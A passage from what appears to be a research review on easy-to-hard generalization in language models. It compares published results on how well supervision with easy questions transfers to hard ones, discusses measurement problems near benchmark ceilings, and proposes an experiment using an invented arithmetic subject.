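Another experiment suggests that small models need more than a few hints to answer hard questions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model received up to ten yes/no answers from a stronger model while working on each question. This recovered 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks, but only 7% to 38% on harder ones. The comparison with easy supervision is loose, because these answers were specific to each question, whereas demonstrations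 are the same for every question. Still, if small models mostly had the knowledge for hard questions and needed only a few hints to use it, the recovery should not have dropped so much.

### An experiment with an invented subject

Nobody knows exactly what a model learned about real school subjects in pretraining. An invented subject would solve this problem. Researchers could write a short textbook that defines two new operations, such as *a* ◇ *b* = 2*a* + *b* and *a* ★ *b* = *ab* − 1, and explains them in prose with no quiz questions. They would train one copy of a base model on the textbook and another on unrelated text of the same length.

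Easy questions would use only ◇, as in 3 ◇ 4 = 10. Hard questions would use both ◇ and ★, as in (3 ◇ 4) ★ 2 = 10 × 2 − 1 = 19. Because no easy question contains ★, easy supervision cannot teach its meaning. If the copy given the textbook improves on hard questions after easy supervision and the other copy does not, the improvement must depend on what the first copy learned from the textbook.

To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would give the copy with the textbook several kinds of examples. The table shows the expected gain on hard questions if each explanation alone accounted for everything. "Full" means the gain would match that from the same number of correctly answered hard questions under that explanation.

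| Examples | Answer format | Habit of answering correctly | Existing subject knowledge | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, right answers | Full | Full | Little | None |
| Easy questions, random answers | Full | Little | Partial | None |
| Easy questions, right answers | Full | Full | Full | Little |

The result would probably be a mixture. If trivial questions recovered half of the gap and easy questions with right answers recovered nearly all of it, about half of the gain would come from the format and the habit of answering correctly, and most of the rest from access to the subject. Using random answers on the trivial questions would help separate the effect of the format from that of the habit.

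The number of examples should range from about ten to several thousand, and the EDL should be measured on questions as difficult as the training questions. A falling EDL per example would support elicitation, provided the model had first practised the format on trivial questions. To test independence from difficulty, the researchers could add levels with two, four and eight uses of ★ and check whether the gap between easy and hard supervision widens.

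The experiment only works if the model has learned the textbook. It may learn a few pages of new text much less well than school science, which appears thousands of times in the pretraining data. The researchers should therefore first supervise both copies with a few hard questions. If the copy with the textbook still does no better than the other, it has too little stored knowledge for any examples to bring out, and a failure with easy examples would not be evidence about whether easy supervision elicits knowledge.

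## Model size and model strength

If supervision on easy questions brings out what a model already knows, it might work better on larger models, which have usually learned more in pretraining. Developers also need to know whether it keeps working as models improve, because people will struggle most to label questions for models that outperform experts.

Accuracy on hard questions, the shortfall (how many points the easy-trained model scores below the hard-trained one) and the SGR can change independently as models grow. Suppose a small model scores 30% zero-shot, 38% after easy training and 40% after hard training, while a large one scores 80%, 81% and 82%. The large model is much more accurate and has half the shortfall, but its SGR is 50%, compared with 80% for the small model.

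### Llama-2 at three sizes

Hase and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama-2 on college questions from MMLU, with ten high-school or college questions as demonstrations.

| Parameters | Zero-shot | Easy demonstrations | Hard demonstrations | Shortfall | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | −0.4 points | 110% |
| 13 billion | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 0.4 points | 75% |
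| 70 billion | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 0.1 points | 98% |

They conclude that the SGR is close to 100% at every size. The shortfall is better evidence for this than the SGR itself. It never exceeds 0.4 points, or two to three of the 603 questions, while accuracy with easy demonstrations rises by almost 18 points from the smallest model to the largest. The middle model's SGR of 75% means little, because three more correct answers would have raised it above 100%.

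In the table, the gain from easy demonstrations doesn't rise consistently with model size. It was 4.6 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 5.2 for the largest. Without demonstrations, the smallest model scored only about six points above guessing, so it probably had little knowledge of college science for the demonstrations to bring out, yet it gained nearly as much as the largest.

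Learning the answer format could explain this. Hase and colleagues wrote trivial questions that show only the format. These raised Llama-2-70b's college score from 48.8% to 52.7%, while college demonstrations raised it to 53.6% in the same experiment, so the trivial questions recovered 81% of the gap. For Mixtral, they recovered 60%, raising the score from 48.6% to 53.0%, compared with 55.9% for college demonstrations. If the format accounts for a similar share of the gain in smaller models, the SGR would be high at every size, regardless of how much the models know about the subject.

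The results for other large models are similar. With high-school demonstrations, the SGR on college questions was between 88% and 102% for Llama-2-70b, its chat version, Mixtral and Qwen-72B. Hard demonstrations added only 4.0 to 6.6 points for these four models, so the differences between their SGRs are well within the noise.

### Fine-tuning models of different sizes

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in all seven of their models, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate, but fine-tuning on one difficulty bin still did little to improve performance on distant bins. They infer that the pattern comes from the data rather than the model.

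That inference is plausible for this range of sizes, but the grids can hide differences between models because they use the same ten bins for every model. A question in the middle bin may be far too hard for a 1-billion-parameter model and easy for a 14-billion-parameter one, so the same distance in bins isn't the same increase in difficulty for both.

Large models also have less room to improve on easy questions. If a model already answers 97% of the easiest bin correctly, training on hard questions can raise that score by at most three points but could lower it by much more. Hard-to-easy generalization may look worse in a larger model simply because its zero-shot score is higher. This limited room for improvement can't explain weak transfer to the hardest bins, where even large models make many mistakes.

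Liu and colleagues found a clearer effect of model strength. Given the same data, their 7-billion-parameter model was more likely than their 1.5-billion-parameter model to learn from hard problems, so it benefited from a wider range of difficulty.

They also made a model stronger without making it larger. Before the main fine-tuning on synthetic word problems, they trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with two to six operations and another on problems with two to eight. The second copy scored highest with harder fine-tuning data than the first copy did. Fine-tuning also still improved the second copy's starting score at difficulties where it no longer helped the first.

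Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer hard problems to generalize well because it has to change less to fit them. However, the second copy had already trained on 4,000 extra problems with seven or eight operations, so its advantage may come from practice with longer problems. A generally more capable model might not behave the same way.

If stronger models learn more from hard data, the SGR could fall as models improve, even if easy training helps as much as before. For example, if one model gains eight points from easy data and ten from hard data, and a stronger one gains eight and sixteen, the SGR falls from 80% to 50%. The Llama-2 results show no such decline, but ten demonstrations may be too few for a model to learn much from hard questions at any size.

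### The easy-to-hard experiments with GPT-4 models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, covers the widest range of model sizes. It uses base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The paper is mainly about training a strong model on a weak model's labels, including its mistakes. The appendix describes separate experiments in which models train on easy examples with correct labels.

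For the weak labels, they report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which resembles the SGR but subtracts the weak model's score instead of the strong model's zero-shot score. Hase and colleagues object that a strong model can far outperform a weak one without any supervision. In their Llama-2 results, for example, if the baseline were the 7-billion-parameter model's 35.4%, Llama-2-70b would recover (48.3 − 35.4) / (53.6 − 35.4) = 71% of the gap before seeing any examples. A high PGR is therefore not comparable to a high SGR.

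#### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues first tested easy-to-hard generalization on chess puzzles from Lichess, which rates each puzzle by how well people do on it. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff that ranged from 800 to 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles. The models had to predict only the first move, but the rating applies to the whole solution, so some highly rated puzzles may have an easy first move.

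Easy training generally improved the models on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training set, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse. The SGR would therefore be around zero or negative wherever hard training improves on the zero-shot score. Burns and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as strong across the board. They are referring to accuracy, and a large model can solve many hard puzzles after easy training even if the training didn't help.

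This resembles the pattern in Kordi and colleagues' grids, where training improves results at nearby difficulty levels but has no effect or hurts at distant ones, except that here people rated the difficulty. The training sets were also hundreds of times larger than those of Hase and colleagues, so a shortage of easy data probably isn't the cause.

#### Language tasks

The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each example by the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with all larger models. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets an example wrong, the example's difficulty is the size of the third-smallest model. They then trained models only on examples up to a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of examples the same.

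Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, even though all the labels were correct. For smaller models, accuracy rose and then fell, usually once the training set included examples too difficult for the model. Large models often did well even when trained on easy examples alone. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the best difficulty depends on the model's strength.

However, the experiment doesn't give an SGR, because Burns and colleagues tested on questions of all difficulties, and raising the difficulty limit added harder examples to the easy ones instead of replacing them. The results show the benefit of a wider mixture, which could be quite different from the benefit of hard examples alone.

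In a third experiment, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and many such comparisons were combined into difficulty ratings. On MATH, the ratings rose with the difficulty levels people had assigned. On some language tasks, the ratings agreed poorly with other measures, partly because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra text can make a question easier for a small model.

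Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples generalized very well by this measure, and their accuracy rose more steeply with model size than that of models trained on a weak model's labels. Burns and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn that errors in GPT-4's difficulty ratings could make generalization look better than it is. If GPT-4 rates many hard questions as easy, a model trained on the easy group has also trained on hard questions.

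### The SGR near the ceiling

The SGR becomes almost impossible to measure when a model answers nearly everything correctly without supervision. In this made-up example, a weak and a strong model each take a test of 600 hard questions.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 300 correct (50.0%) | 575 correct (95.8%) |
| Easy-trained | 348 correct (58.0%) | 579 correct (96.5%) |
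| Hard-trained | 360 correct (60.0%) | 580 correct (96.7%) |
| SGR | 48 / 60 = 80% | 4 / 5 = 80% |
| SGR if the easy-trained model gets three fewer right | 45 / 60 = 75% | 1 / 5 = 20% |

More questions would help, but the strong model needs far more of them than the weak one. Suppose exactly one of the easy-trained and hard-trained versions is right on 20% of the questions for the weak model, and on 2% for the strong model. Measuring the shortfall with a standard error of a tenth of the gap would then take about 2,000 questions for the weak model and 29,000 for the strong one. MMLU has fewer than 16,000 questions across all subjects.

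A difference of one or two answers could also depend on which model happens to agree with errors in the answer key. At the rate that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU's college science questions, a 600-question test would have about 37 flawed questions, more than the 25 that the strong model gets wrong.

Frontier models already scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and MMLU by early 2025. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, even Llama-2-70b scored 91.8% on ARC with ten demonstrations of mixed difficulty. A new measurement of supervision gap recovered (SGR) on these tests would therefore reveal little about current frontier models, whether the result was 20% or 120%.

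The shortfall remains meaningful when a model's score is near the ceiling. In the example, the strong model's shortfall is one question, so a developer has no reason to pay for hard labels for that test. But such a small shortfall is not evidence of successful easy-to-hard generalization, because the model hardly needed any supervision.

### Harder exams and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of easy, hard and zero-shot scores on harder exams with frontier models from 2025 or 2026. Kordi and colleagues tried the graduate-level questions of GPQA-Extended, but the bins were too small, and they tested the newer Qwen3 models only zero-shot. Liu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GPQA's science questions but did not report separate scores for easy and hard questions.

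More recent work on easy-to-hard generalization has moved away from graded exams. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks, such as telling correct GSM8K solutions from incorrect ones. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

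Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to the solutions, such as extra exclamation marks or a character who agrees with one of the two answers. These features were unrelated to correctness, but the most noticeable ones made the probes less accurate. In another test, the probes had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and most methods picked up the statements' political leaning instead. They argue that standard benchmarks overstate performance because correctness is usually the most prominent difference between the answers.

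A model may have learned to recognise both what is true and what an expert would typically answer. The two usually coincide on easy questions, so training on easy questions doesn't teach the model which one to follow on exam questions too hard for people to label. The available tests don't show whether stronger models are better or worse at making this distinction, since most used only one model size.

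A useful repeat would need an exam on which current models still make many mistakes and a set of hard questions with carefully checked answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a candidate, since Zhai and colleagues confirmed or corrected 1,811 of its questions. Ten of these could be the hard demonstrations, and nearly all the others could be the test. Undergraduate questions could be the easy demonstrations.

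Hard demonstrations may not help a model even when it has plenty of room to improve. Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations no longer helped recent instruction-tuned models on MATH, even though these models still made mistakes. If hard demonstrations also add nothing on the new exam, the SGR will again have a denominator near zero. Researchers would then have to find a form of hard supervision that improves the model, perhaps reinforcement learning, before they could measure how much of that improvement easy questions provide.
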